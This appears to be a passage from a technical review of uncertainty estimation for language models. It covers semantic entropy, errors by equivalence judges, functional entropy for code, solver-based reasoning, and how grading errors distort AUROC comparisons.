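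In their model, each of $n$ answers independently has one of three meanings, with unknown probabilities $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and $\theta_3$. The judge compares every pair of answers. If the two answers have meanings $a$ and $b$, it declares them equivalent with probability

$$q + \Delta M_{ab}$$

The table $M$ gives the pattern of the judge's errors, and $\Delta$ measures how strongly the meanings affect its verdicts. In the simplest pattern, $M_{ab}$ is 1 when meanings $a$ and $b$ are the same and 0 otherwise. The judge then declares two outputs equivalent with probability $q$ if their meanings differ and $q + \Delta$ if they match. The method has access to $q$, $\Delta$ and $M$ but not to the meanings.

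For the simplest pattern, we can estimate the entropy without deciding which answer has which meaning. Let $A_{ij}$ be 1 if the judge matches answers $i$ and $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and define

$$X_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij} - q}{\Delta}$$

The mean of $X_{ij}$ is 1 if answers $i$ and $j$ have the same meaning and 0 otherwise. The average of $X_{ij}$ over all pairs estimates $\sum_c \theta_c^2$, the probability that two answers share a meaning. The average of $X_{ij}X_{jk}$ over all triples estimates $\sum_c \theta_c^3$. For probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these sums are 0.46 and 0.244. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, the two sums determine them up to order, which is enough to compute the entropy.

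The drawback is that the $X_{ij}$ are noisy. With $q = 0.5$ and $\Delta = 0.05$, each $X_{ij}$ is either 10 or −10, and each product of two is either 100 or −100, but the averages we need lie between 0 and 1. Products involving more answers are even noisier, so accuracy depends on how many answers a product must include to distinguish the possible distributions.

The number needed depends on the pattern of errors. Suppose the judge has a single rate of false merges but is most likely to recognise matches for the third meaning and least likely for the first, with values of $M$ in the ratio 1 : 2 : 4. Yu and Liu give two distributions that are then hard to tell apart. The first gives the three meanings probabilities of about 51%, 45% and 4% and has an entropy of 0.84 nats. The second gives them about 63%, 13% and 24% and has an entropy of 0.90 nats. Any product that links two, three or four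 answers without forming a loop has the same average under both distributions, and the first difference among such products appears with five answers. Products with loops carry some further information, but too little to improve the rate when the judge is weak.

The table gives the worst-case squared error for each pattern, leaving out constant factors. The last column gives the power $a$ for which the error falls as $n^{-a}$ when $\Delta = n^{-0.55}$.

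| What the method receives | Worst-case squared error | Power at $\beta = 0.55$ |
|---|---|---|
| The true meanings | $1/n$ | 1 |
| Verdicts with the same error rates for every meaning | $(n^3\Delta^4)^{-1/2}$ | 0.40 |
| Verdicts whose error rates depend on the pair of meanings | $(n^4\Delta^6)^{-1/3}$ | 0.23 |
| Verdicts that recognise some meanings better than others, with one rate of false merges | $(n^5\Delta^8)^{-1/5}$ | 0.12 |

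$\beta$ is the number in $\Delta = n^{-\beta}$, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker judge. To get the second power, we substitute $\Delta = n^{-0.55}$ into $n^3\Delta^4$, which gives $n^{3-2.2} = n^{0.8}$. Raising this to the power −1/2 gives $n^{-0.40}$. The same steps give $n^{0.7}$ and a power of 0.23 for the third row, and $n^{0.6}$ and a power of 0.12 for the last.

With 1,000 answers, $\Delta$ is about 0.022, so under the simplest pattern the judge accepts true matches only 2.2 percentage points more often than false ones. Ignoring constant factors, the four errors are 0.001, 0.06, 0.20 and 0.44. When the judge is even weaker, no method can estimate the entropy reliably, however many answers it has. This starts at $\beta = 3/4$ for the second row, at $5/8$ for the last, and at either $2/3$ or $5/8$ for the third, depending on the error pattern.

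These results describe an extreme case, in which $n$ is large and $n\Delta^2$ is small. By contrast, a judge that accepts 90% of true matches and 10% of false ones has $\Delta = 0.8$, so $n\Delta^2 = 6.4$ for ten answers. The powers in the last column also assume that the judge gets weaker as the sample grows. With a fixed judge, adding answers reduces the error faster than those powers imply, because the number of pairs grows with the square of $n$.

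In a large sample, a judge's errors can become negligible even if the judge itself does not improve. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) treats the answers as points in a network and links two points when the judge finds a match. In this model, the judge links true matches with one fixed probability and all other pairs with a lower one. *Spectral clustering* then groups the points using a few eigenvectors of a matrix that describes the links. It therefore draws on all the verdicts at once instead of one comparison per class. If the number of classes is known and none is too small, the error the judge adds to the entropy shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.

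All three papers assume that the judge's errors are independent given the meanings. This is doubtful for an NLI model, which always returns the same verdict for the same two texts. If it confuses "kiwano" with "kiwi", it will do so every time the two words appear, and more samples will only repeat the mistake. The two minimax papers also assume that the judge's error rates are known, but someone would have to measure them on labelled pairs for the kind of question at hand.

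### Meanings that a small sample misses

Even a perfect judge wouldn't remove the small-sample bias. If the three classes have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.90 nats, but estimates from ten samples average only 0.78. One reason is that the rarest class is missing from $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of sets of ten. With 100 samples, the average is only about 0.01 nats too low.

The bias is larger when there are many rare meanings. McCabe and colleagues consider a case in which the second most common class is half as likely as the first, the third is a third as likely as the first, and so on. With only five classes, the rarest appears less than once in ten samples on average.

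They correct for this by estimating the *semantic alphabet size*, which is the total number of classes the model could produce. Let $k$ be the number of classes in the sample and $f_1$ the number of classes that appear only once. The ecologists' method mentioned earlier, the Good–Turing estimate, puts the probability of all the classes seen so far at $1 - f_1/n$. The corresponding estimate of the alphabet size is

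$$\widehat{S} = \frac{kn}{n-f_1}$$

With classes of 6, 3 and 1, the seen classes have an estimated total probability of 0.9, and the alphabet size is $30/9$, or about 3.3. The correction then multiplies each class's share by 0.9, which gives 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09. With $p_c$ for these reduced shares, the corrected entropy is

$$\widehat{H} = -\sum_c \frac{p_c \ln p_c}{1-(1-p_c)^n}$$

The denominator is the probability that a class appears at least once in $n$ samples. Dividing by it gives rare classes extra weight to account for similar ones that the sample missed. The three terms are 0.33, 0.37 and 0.35, which give the corrected entropy of about 1.06 nats mentioned earlier.

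The Good–Turing formula divides by zero when all ten answers are different, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another. They use the second estimate alone in that case and the larger of the two otherwise. This combination had the lowest error of the three entropy estimates they compared for all five models on all four datasets.

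The correction can also make a judge's mistakes worse. Suppose all ten answers mean the same, but the judge puts one of them in a separate class. The entropy should be zero, but the uncorrected formula gives 0.33 nats. The Good–Turing correction raises the estimate to 0.53, because it counts a class with only one answer as evidence of further unseen meanings. McCabe and colleagues' comparison cannot reveal this problem, because the 100-sample values they treat as true come from the same judge. A rare meaning that happens to turn up early can cause a similar overestimate, as it did on three questions for one of their models.

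### Keeping degrees of similarity

Some methods abandon equivalence classes rather than improve them, on the grounds that meaning comes in degrees and a partition discards the difference between a near match and a contradiction. For example, two crisis plans that share five of six recommendations but fall in different classes count as no more alike than two opposite plans.

*Kernel language entropy* keeps some of this information. As McCabe and colleagues describe it, the method runs the NLI model on each pair of answers in both directions and scores each result as 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The two scores add up to the strength $w$ of the link between the answers. The method then computes the matrix $e^{-tL}$, where $L$ describes the network of links and $t$, usually 0.3, controls how far similarity spreads through it. The uncertainty is the von Neumann entropy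 of this matrix, the same measure that *Code-MUE* applies to similarities between programs.

With only two answers, the eigenvalues of $e^{-tL}$ are 1 and $e^{-2wt}$. After dividing them by their sum, we can compute the entropy for some of the possible verdicts:

| Verdicts in the two directions | Link strength | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment, entailment | 2 | 0.54 |
| Entailment, neutral | 1.5 | 0.60 |
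| Neutral, neutral | 1 | 0.65 |
| Contradiction, contradiction | 0 | 0.69 |

Strict two-way entailment gives 0 in the first case and 0.69 in the other three. Kernel language entropy gives a different value in each of the four. Its values are useful only for comparison, since even two equivalent answers get 0.54.

McCabe and colleagues compared how well eleven scores detect wrong answers, which is a fairly direct test of whether degrees of equivalence help. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the number of classes formed by two-way entailment ranked between 7th and 11th. An estimate of the same number from the NLI model's entailment probabilities, made without forming classes, ranked between 1st and 3rd. Kernel language entropy also ranked between 1st and 3rd, while semantic entropy ranked between 7th and 11th. This suggests that forcing the judge's output into classes discards information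 about correctness, at least on short answers from models with 12 billion parameters or fewer.

Embeddings offer another graded measure. Grewal and colleagues convert each of $M$ answers into a vector $e_i$ and subtract the average similarity from 1:

$$\text{SEU} = 1 - \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

The cosine between two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. It was 0.974 for the answers about mitochondria, 0.893 for those about ice and 0.927 for those about mammals, so the pairs that entailment had separated barely raise the uncertainty. With five samples per question, the cosine-based uncertainty score had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for each of three models on three sets of short-answer questions.

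Grewal and colleagues also chose the best threshold for each score on one of these sets. At those thresholds, the embedding score accepted 74% to 78% of the right answers, compared with 56% to 67% for semantic entropy. They interpret this as evidence that semantic entropy overestimates uncertainty. But the embedding score also accepted more of the wrong answers (22% to 33%, compared with 17% to 23%), and a looser threshold always accepts more of both. The difference between the two acceptance rates is a fairer measure, and it was only 3 to 7 percentage points higher for the embedding score.

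Their three examples show only correct answers that embeddings rightly place close together, but embeddings can also place wrong answers close to correct ones. After two-way entailment failed, Shrivastava and colleagues switched to a graded score that compares the embeddings of individual words and ranges from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. To test it, they had a language model rewrite a varied set of answers. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and reordering the text gave 0.17. Changing the meaning while keeping the wording as similar as possible gave 0.37, which is much closer to the scores for paraphrases than to the score for unrelated texts. One of these rewrites contradicted the original by changing a claim that Americans work more hours than before into a claim that they work fewer.

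Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues take a middle course: they keep classes but allow one to lie inside another. In their coronation example, the model gives George VI a total probability of 0.5 and gives "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii" 0.1 each. The remaining 0.2 belongs to answers that did not appear in the sample. Semantic entropy rescales the observed probabilities to add up to 1, which gives 1.07 nats. If all the observed probabilities were half as large, 0.6 would be missing, but rescaling would still give 1.07.

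Their method divides the probability of "queen elizabeth" equally between Elizabeth II and any other Queen Elizabeth. It spreads the missing probability evenly over all possible answers, including one not yet seen. The entropy is then 1.27 nats when 0.2 is missing and 1.52 nats when 0.6 is missing, so the second case correctly looks more uncertain. They report that this beat seven other methods on short answers. It may work less well on long answers, where the missing probability is mostly other wordings of the same answers. The score would then again depend on how many ways a sentence can be phrased.

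Graded scores also lack some of what classes provide. An average similarity does not identify a largest class, so it cannot by itself select an answer by vote. It also gives no lower bound on error, whereas disagreement between classes gives one when the check is exact and only one answer is correct. Two correct answers can have a cosine similarity of 0.9, so a similarity below 1 does not prove that either is wrong.

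## On the same task, does a stricter check predict errors better?

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' experiments on free text, where a fallible model compared the answers. Agreement between SQL results had an AUROC of 0.61 in Richardson's experiment, where a computer compared the tables without error. The questions, models and grading also differed, so these figures don't show that a fallible check works better. A fair test keeps the samples the same and changes only the check. Two studies come fairly close, one on code and one on logic.

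### Sorting the same programs in two ways

*Functional Entropy* tests five models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three versions of Gemini 2.5) on 1,711 problems: 1,055 in Python, 386 in Java and 270 in SQL. For each problem, the model wrote one program by always choosing the most probable token, then ten more at temperature 1. The score was used to predict whether the first program was correct. A Python or Java program counted as correct if it passed every unit test, and a SQL query if it produced the same output as a reference query.

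The researchers sorted the same eleven programs into classes in two ways. In the first, a DeBERTa model tested for entailment, as is done with free text. In the second, Gemini 2.5 Flash read two programs at a time and judged, without running them, whether they were functionally equivalent. Functional entropy is the entropy over the second set of classes. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models and includes a score that measures similarity without forming classes.

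| Score | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy or number of classes, NLI model | 0.50–0.53, and 0.74 once | 0.48–0.56 | 0.47–0.58 |
| Entropy over classes, language-model judge | 0.83–0.86 | 0.63–0.70 | 0.67–0.84 |
| Similarity of code embeddings | 0.72–0.80 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.67–0.73 |

The NLI model put all eleven programs in one class on more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems. One likely reason is that NLI models are trained on ordinary sentences, and two attempts at the same programming task look much alike even when one has a bug. With long answers about a military crisis, two-way entailment did the opposite and separated nearly every pair.

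The entropy can still predict errors when the NLI model merges all the programs for most problems into a single class. Suppose the first program is wrong on half of the problems, and 80% of problems end with a single class. If the first program were wrong on all of the other 20%, the entropy would be above zero for 40% of the wrong programs and none of the right ones. With ties counted as half, the AUROC would be $0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. AUROCs close to 0.5 therefore mean that the NLI model's few splits had little to do with correctness.

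The same NLI model did much better when the researchers kept its probabilities instead of turning them into classes. They averaged the probability that the first program and each sample do not contradict each other, which gave AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL. On Python, this closed about half the gap between NLI classes and functional entropy. McCabe and colleagues found something similar on free text, where estimating the number of meanings from entailment probabilities worked better than counting classes.

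The closest comparable score for the judge is the share of the ten samples that it marks as equivalent to the first program. This share had a higher AUROC than the NLI probabilities in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language. Its lead reached 0.16 on Python, but the two scores were about equal on SQL. The researchers suggest that SQL resembles English closely enough for an NLI model to interpret part of it.

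On Java, the judge did better than the NLI classes and code embeddings, but barely better than CodeBLEU, which compares the wording and structure of programs. Functional entropy averaged 0.674 over the five models, and CodeBLEU averaged 0.672. The researchers attribute the weak results to Java's rigid boilerplate, which leaves less room for samples to vary.

The benchmark may be another reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 91% of the Python problems and GPT-4o-mini solved 51%, but on the Java problems, which are translations of basic Python exercises, they solved 53% and 56%. Since the much stronger model did no better on the Java problems, many of the failures there may come from unclear descriptions or unusual tests. All the samples for a problem would then tend to fail together, and no equivalence check could detect those failures.

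### The better judge also makes mistakes

To validate the judge, the researchers ran the samples for 444 of the Python problems. For both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o-mini, the strongest and weakest models on Python, 96% of the classes with more than one member contained only programs that gave the same outputs on the benchmark's tests. For SQL, they compared only whether each query passed or failed. By that measure, 97% of the classes for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 93% for GPT-4o-mini were consistent.

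The SQL percentages are weak evidence that the judge avoids false merges. GPT-4o-mini solved only 21% of the SQL problems, so many of its classes probably contain only failing queries. Such a class counts as consistent even if each query fails in a different way.

False splits were more common. Among Python programs with identical outputs, the judge placed 10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 18% of GPT-4o-mini's outside the largest class. For SQL, where the researchers treated all correct queries for a problem as equivalent, the rates were 45% and 42%.

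These rates are upper bounds, because queries that match on the test database may differ on another one. Under the SQL prompt, the judge should separate two queries if their results would differ on any valid database, so some of the apparent false splits may be correct. Under the looser prompt for Python and Java, programs count as equivalent despite "minor variations in edge case handling", so even a judge that followed it perfectly would merge some programs that an exact check would separate.

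*Functional Entropy* argues that false splits did not damage the ranking, since the AUROCs stayed high. But this doesn't show how high they would have been without the false splits. Suppose all eleven queries for a problem are correct and equivalent, but the judge groups only six together and puts each of the other five in a separate class. The entropy rises from 0 to 1.42 nats, which makes a correct answer look very doubtful.

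False splits can also accidentally improve error prediction, which may be why text agreement beat result agreement in Richardson's experiment. If the number of ways a model writes the same query reflects the question's difficulty, an exact check would discard that information and could have a lower AUROC.

The researchers also tried two other judges with the strongest and weakest models on Python and SQL, which gives a rough idea of how much the judge's quality matters. The AUROC of functional entropy changed by at most 0.012 with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and fell by up to 0.034 with GPT-4o-mini. By comparison, replacing the NLI classes with the original judge's classes raised AUROC by more than 0.3 for most models on Python. An exact check may therefore add little on these tasks, but this is uncertain because the researchers report no error rates for the other two judges, and all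 three may share the mistakes that an exact check would correct.

A language-model judge can also give different verdicts on the same pair of queries. The researchers repeated the scoring ten times on GPT-4o-mini's queries for 100 SQL problems. The share of samples judged equivalent to the first query predicted errors with an AUROC that ranged from 0.74 to 0.80 across the repeats. The order of the samples doesn't affect this share, so the variation must come from the judge.

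### Answering directly or through a solver

In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) had five models answer true-or-false reasoning questions both directly in text and by writing a program in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers. The solver Z3 then worked out the answer from the program.

Translating questions into logic raised accuracy on some datasets and lowered it sharply on others. Each question in the ProofWriter dataset includes all the facts and rules needed to answer it. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite answered 41% of these questions correctly in text and 75% through the solver. On StrategyQA, which requires general knowledge, its accuracy fell from 68% to 45%. OpenAI's o3-mini improved from 89% to 94% on ProofWriter but fell from 94.5% to 50% on FOLIO, a set of first-order logic problems. The solver reasons correctly from the formulas it receives,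 so the losses must come mainly from the programs that the models wrote.

Ganguly and colleagues then tested which scores predict errors in the solver's answers. Text agreement measures how consistent the model's direct answers are, and solver agreement measures how consistent the solver's results are across sampled programs. The counts of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the error rates the paper reports.

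| Model and dataset | Wrong solver answers | AUROC, text agreement | AUROC, solver agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, StrategyQA | 22 of 100 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3, StrategyQA | 37 of 100 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| o3-mini, ProofWriter | 2 of 101 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, ProofWriter | 38 of 200 | 0.55 | 0.74 |

On StrategyQA, text agreement and solver agreement predicted errors about equally well. The large gap between them for o3-mini on ProofWriter is based on only two wrong answers. Pairing each wrong answer with each of the 99 right ones gives 198 pairs, of which text agreement ranked the equivalent of 178 correctly and solver agreement 141. A third wrong answer could have reversed the order of the two scores.

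The result for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite is more reliable. With 38 errors in 200 answers, the gap of 0.18 is about two and a half standard errors, even if we treat the two scores as independent. The gap may arise because text agreement was measured on the model's direct answers, which were right only 41% of the time, but was used to predict errors in the solver's answers. Agreement is likely to be more informative when the samples come from the same process as the answer.

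Both scores in this comparison check whether short verdicts such as "true" and "false" match, which is trivial to do exactly. They differ in how the system reaches its verdict, not in how strictly they check equivalence. Because neither score compares the formulas, the experiment can't show whether grouping equivalent formulas would predict errors better than grouping verdicts.

### A score from syntax alone

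The highest AUROC for a single score in Ganguly and colleagues' study came from one that ignores both meaning and verdicts. A grammar for SMT-LIB consists of rules for building programs. For example, one rule may allow a program to contain a list of commands, and another may allow a formula to consist of an operator and its arguments. The method parses the sampled programs and counts how often they use each rule. For each type of expression $A$, it computes the entropy of the choice between rules,

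$$H(A) = -\sum_r p(r)\log_2 p(r)$$

where $p(r)$ is the fraction of the time that the programs build $A$ with rule $r$. If they use one rule three-quarters of the time and another for the rest, $H(A)$ is 0.81 bits. *Grammar entropy* is the average over all types of expression, weighted by how often each occurs.

Grammar entropy is very different from grouping by meaning. The two readings of "Everyone who studies math or physics and works hard will succeed" contain the same symbols and connectives in a different arrangement. They use every rule equally often, so grammar entropy cannot detect when a model's samples are split between them. The score is also usually above zero even when all the samples are identical, because a single program uses a variety of rules. It may therefore partly measure how complicated the question is.

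For o3-mini on ProofWriter, grammar entropy had an AUROC of 0.93, but the reported error rate of 1.06% corresponds to only one wrong answer in 94. With one wrong answer, the AUROC is the fraction of right answers that rank below it, here 86 of 93, with one more tied. A score unrelated to errors would do this well about 8% of the time, and the study tried 19 scores based on the grammar.

None of the 100 AUROCs in the paper's main table is below 0.5, although many are so close to it that some should have fallen below it by chance. The direction of each score (whether high values count as a warning) was therefore probably chosen after seeing the results, which would make an AUROC of 0.93 about twice as likely to occur by chance. The paper also reports that grammar entropy removed 100% of the errors when the system abstained on 10% of the questions, but there was only one error to remove.

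The results are less impressive where there were more errors to predict. Grammar entropy had an AUROC of 0.74 for o3-mini and 0.71 for DeepSeek-V3 on StrategyQA, but only 0.54 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite on ProofWriter. For DeepSeek-V3, grammar entropy did better than either kind of agreement, so it may be a useful extra signal for some models.

### How grading errors distort AUROC

Even with the same judge and models, functional entropy averaged 0.85 on Python and 0.67 on Java. A difference of this size between free text and a formal language could therefore come entirely from the task rather than the equivalence check. Grading errors make such comparisons even harder to interpret.

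On free text, another model or a measure of word overlap usually decides whether an answer is right, and both make mistakes. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, show what happens when these mistakes are unrelated to the uncertainty score. Let $a$ be the fraction of answers graded right that really are right, and $b$ the fraction of answers graded wrong that really are wrong. When we pick one answer from each group, there are three possibilities:

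- With probability $ab$, both grades are correct, and the score ranks the pair correctly with probability $\text{AUROC}$.
- With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$, both grades are wrong, and the probability is $1-\text{AUROC}$.
- Otherwise, the two answers are both right or both wrong, and the probability is one-half.

Adding these up gives

$$\text{measured AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + (a+b-1)\left(\text{AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

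The errors pull every score towards 0.5 but keep the scores in the same order, as long as $a+b$ is greater than 1.

The size of the effect depends on the share of answers that are right. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.9, and the grader misjudges 10% of answers at random. If half of the answers are right, $a$ and $b$ are both 0.9, and the measured AUROC is 0.82. If 90% are right, $a$ is 0.99, but $b$ is only 0.5 because half of the answers the grader marks wrong are actually right. The measured AUROC is then about 0.70, so the same score with the same grader looks much worse on the easier task.

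Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a simpler formula for labels that flip at random with probability $p$:

$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-2p)\,\text{AUROC} + p$$

It agrees with the first formula when half of the answers are right. When 90% are right, it still gives 0.82 in this example, so it can badly understate the damage on easy tasks.

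### When the grader and the score share a bias

Grading errors are more harmful when they correlate with the uncertainty score, because they can then change which method looks best. Answer length often causes this correlation. Suppose the reference answer is "Canberra" and the model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra". ROUGE-L F1, a popular overlap measure, combines the share of the answer's words that match (one in six) with the share of the reference's words that match (all of them). The result is 0.29, so a grader that requires 0.5 marks the answer wrong. The answer's length also lowers the probability of its exact string, so a score based on that probability flags it as uncertain. The evaluation then counts this correct answer as a detected error.

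Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods with seven graders, four models and four question-answering datasets. When the grader used word overlap or embeddings, counting the tokens or characters in an answer was competitive with real uncertainty methods. When a language model did the grading, length ranked last. On 450 answers, each labelled by four people, the language-model graders agreed best with the human labels.

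Probability-based semantic entropy can inherit this length bias, although the version that counts samples avoids this source of it. A language-model grader can also share other biases with the score. Santilli and colleagues warn against using the same model to compute the uncertainty and grade the answers. If that model treats "kiwano" and "kiwi" as the same fruit, it will merge samples that contain the two names, which raises the confidence, and it will accept "kiwi" when the reference is "kiwano". A wrong answer then looks confident and correct, which inflates the AUROC. The SQL experiments had the same problem when one database supplied both the classes and the labels.

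Researchers can also make a favoured method look better through their choice of grader. Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each method ranked among the best three on question-answering datasets. Using the average of several language-model judges, semantic entropy and the probability of the least likely token each did so 12.5% of the time. With the most favourable grader for each method, the share rose to 33% for semantic entropy and 50% for the probability of the least likely token.

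Even without such a choice, AUROC estimates from a single judge varied with a standard deviation of up to 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. Averaging the results from four judges roughly halved that standard deviation.

Tasks with exact grading avoid the problem, and Ielanskyi and colleagues included two such tasks, code with unit tests and writing whose requirements a program can verify. The best uncertainty methods on these tasks often differed from the best ones on question answering. They also graded the writing tasks with language models that compared each output with a reference text. Most of these graders ranked the methods differently from the exact grader, because a text can meet all the requirements without resembling the reference. Only the largest models came close to the exact grader's ranking, and only with an adapted prompt.

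Even an exact grading procedure can mislabel outputs if the reference is wrong, and many SQL reference queries are wrong. Labels in both domains therefore contain errors, but the kinds and rates of error differ, and no general correction makes the AUROCs comparable.

### Good ranking with poor calibration

Comparisons between domains can also be confusing because tables may report calibration for one and ranking for the other. A common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of answers with similar confidence. For o3-mini on ProofWriter, grammar entropy ranked errors well, with an AUROC of 0.93, but was poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.44. Solver agreement had an ECE of 0.85 although about 98% of the answers were right, so its values corresponded to an average confidence of only about 13%. This could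 happen if 87% agreement was read as an 87% chance of error.

Conversely, confidence scores can match accuracy well and still rank answers poorly. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, asked Llama-3.3-70B to state its confidence in answers about tables. Adjusting the stated values to match observed accuracy reduced the ECE from 0.315 to below 0.05. The adjustment didn't change the order of the answers, so the AUROC stayed at 0.518 and a user could still hardly tell which answers to trust.

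Voss also concludes that models are much more overconfident about tables than about text, based on calibration errors of 0.35 to 0.64 on tables and 0.10 to 0.15 reported elsewhere for text. The table figures use a smoothed version of the ECE, which gives 0.64 for GPT-4o-mini where the ordinary ECE gives 0.30. The gap between tables and text may be real, but part of its apparent size comes from the smoothed formula.

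### The missing experiment

None of these studies compares exact, tested and judged equivalence on the same samples. *Functional Entropy* came close, because it ran the samples for 444 Python problems during validation. It could have compared testing with judging directly by grouping those samples by their outputs and computing the AUROC for the resulting classes. An exact check needs a more restricted language, such as the SQL queries that mix DISTINCT with ordinary duplicates and whose equivalence can be decided by a search up to a known size.

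A researcher could sample 20 such queries per question and group them in four ways: by text, by an exact procedure, by their results on one database and by a language model's verdicts. The graded query should stay the same across all four groupings. If the researcher graded the majority answer from each grouping instead, that answer could change, and the scores would no longer predict the same errors. Experts would correct the reference queries, and the exact procedure would then compare each graded query with its reference. Using this procedure for both grouping and grading would not create a shared bias, because it makes no mistakes.

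The study would need far more errors than the logic experiment had. With 500 right and 500 wrong answers, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.014. Estimates of the differences between checks would be more precise, since every check would be evaluated on the same answers. A sample of this size should be enough to detect a gain of about 0.03.

The exact classes would also allow the judge's false merges and false splits to be corrected separately. If correcting only the merges raised the AUROC, the increase would show how much they had inflated confidence in incorrect queries. If correcting only the splits lowered the AUROC, variation in how a model writes the same query would itself help predict errors.

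## Why can samples agree and be wrong, or differ and be right?

Even with a perfect equivalence check, ten samples can agree on a wrong answer, or give ten different answers that are all correct. Agreement is evidence of correctness only if the model's mistakes vary from sample to sample, and disagreement proves a mistake only if the request has a single correct answer.

### Errors that every sample repeats

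A *consistent error* is a wrong answer that the model gives in nearly every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) take the model's answer at temperature zero, sample 15 more at temperature 0.5, and call a wrong answer consistent only if all 16 match under two-way entailment.

Among nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on trivia and science questions, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' mistakes, so agreement between samples is a weaker sign of correctness than the falling error rate suggests.

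Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 when all the wrong answers were inconsistent, but only 0.36 to 0.54 when they were all consistent. Much of this gap follows from how consistent errors are defined. They have zero entropy in the samples used to identify them, and correct answers can at best tie with that, so the AUROC on those samples can't exceed 0.5.

Methods that don't use agreement provide a more informative test. Asking the model whether its answer was true gave AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75 on consistent errors. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict errors from the model's internal activations, reached 0.75 to 0.86. The activations therefore contain some evidence of errors that the samples don't reveal, but the probe needs labelled examples to find it.

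Tan and colleagues do not establish the causes but suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases from later training. A model may also have a habit unrelated to the question. If it tends to pick the second option when it doesn't know the answer, its samples will agree whether or not that option is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* shuffled the options in GPQA's multiple-choice questions and found that part of the agreement came from the position of the options.

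More samples don't help with any of these errors. If a model answers "Sydney" with probability 0.95, a thousand samples only estimate that probability more precisely.

### Misread requests

Code models can also misread a task in the same way every time. When Ravuri and Amarasinghe tested functional clustering on HumanEval, four wrong programs passed the threshold for a 2% error rate, and all four came from misreadings. After they added a clarifying sentence to each task, the model solved all four with high confidence.

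One task is to evaluate an expression built from a list of operators and a list of numbers. The added sentence is a warning not to apply the operators in the order given, which would give 15 instead of 9 for 2 + 3 × 4 − 5. Another task is to decide whether the length of the overlap between two intervals is prime. The interval from 2 to 3 has length 1, which is not prime, but it contains two whole numbers, and 2 is prime. The added sentence defines the length as the difference between the endpoints.

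Ravuri and Amarasinghe conclude that specifications need to be clearer, but both descriptions already included an example that ruled out the misreading. The people who wrote the added sentences also knew what the model had got wrong, which a user wouldn't know. The paper's claim that all remaining failures are misunderstandings of the specification is too broad, because its audit of LiveCodeBench also found wrong algorithms.

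Samples can agree even when a request has two readings. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) describes a task that asks for "repeating" connections to be removed from a graph. If the connections are AB, AB and BC, this could mean deleting both copies of AB or only the second. The task's example supported the first reading, but all 20 programs sampled from DeepSeek-V3 followed the second. Their semantic entropy was zero, and all of them failed the example.

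### Do other models make the same mistakes?

A second model can expose a consistent error if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's consistent errors. They therefore had a second model read each answer, trained a probe on its activations, and combined it with the original probe. This raised the AUROC on consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.

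Part of this gain may come from the second model having more knowledge. For science answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the second model's size mattered more than its family. The AUROC was 0.825 without a second model, 0.845 with the small Llama 3.2 3B, 0.869 with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 0.879 with Llama 3.1 70B.

Other studies found more overlap between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated link between the two.

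Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why different mistakes may help less than expected. Suppose two models accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$. The probability that both accept it is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If both models have an error rate of 20% and $\rho = 0.36$, they both accept the same 9.8% of false claims. Lowering $\rho$ to 0.26 reduces this share to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% while keeping $\rho$ at 0.36 reduces it to 6.8%.

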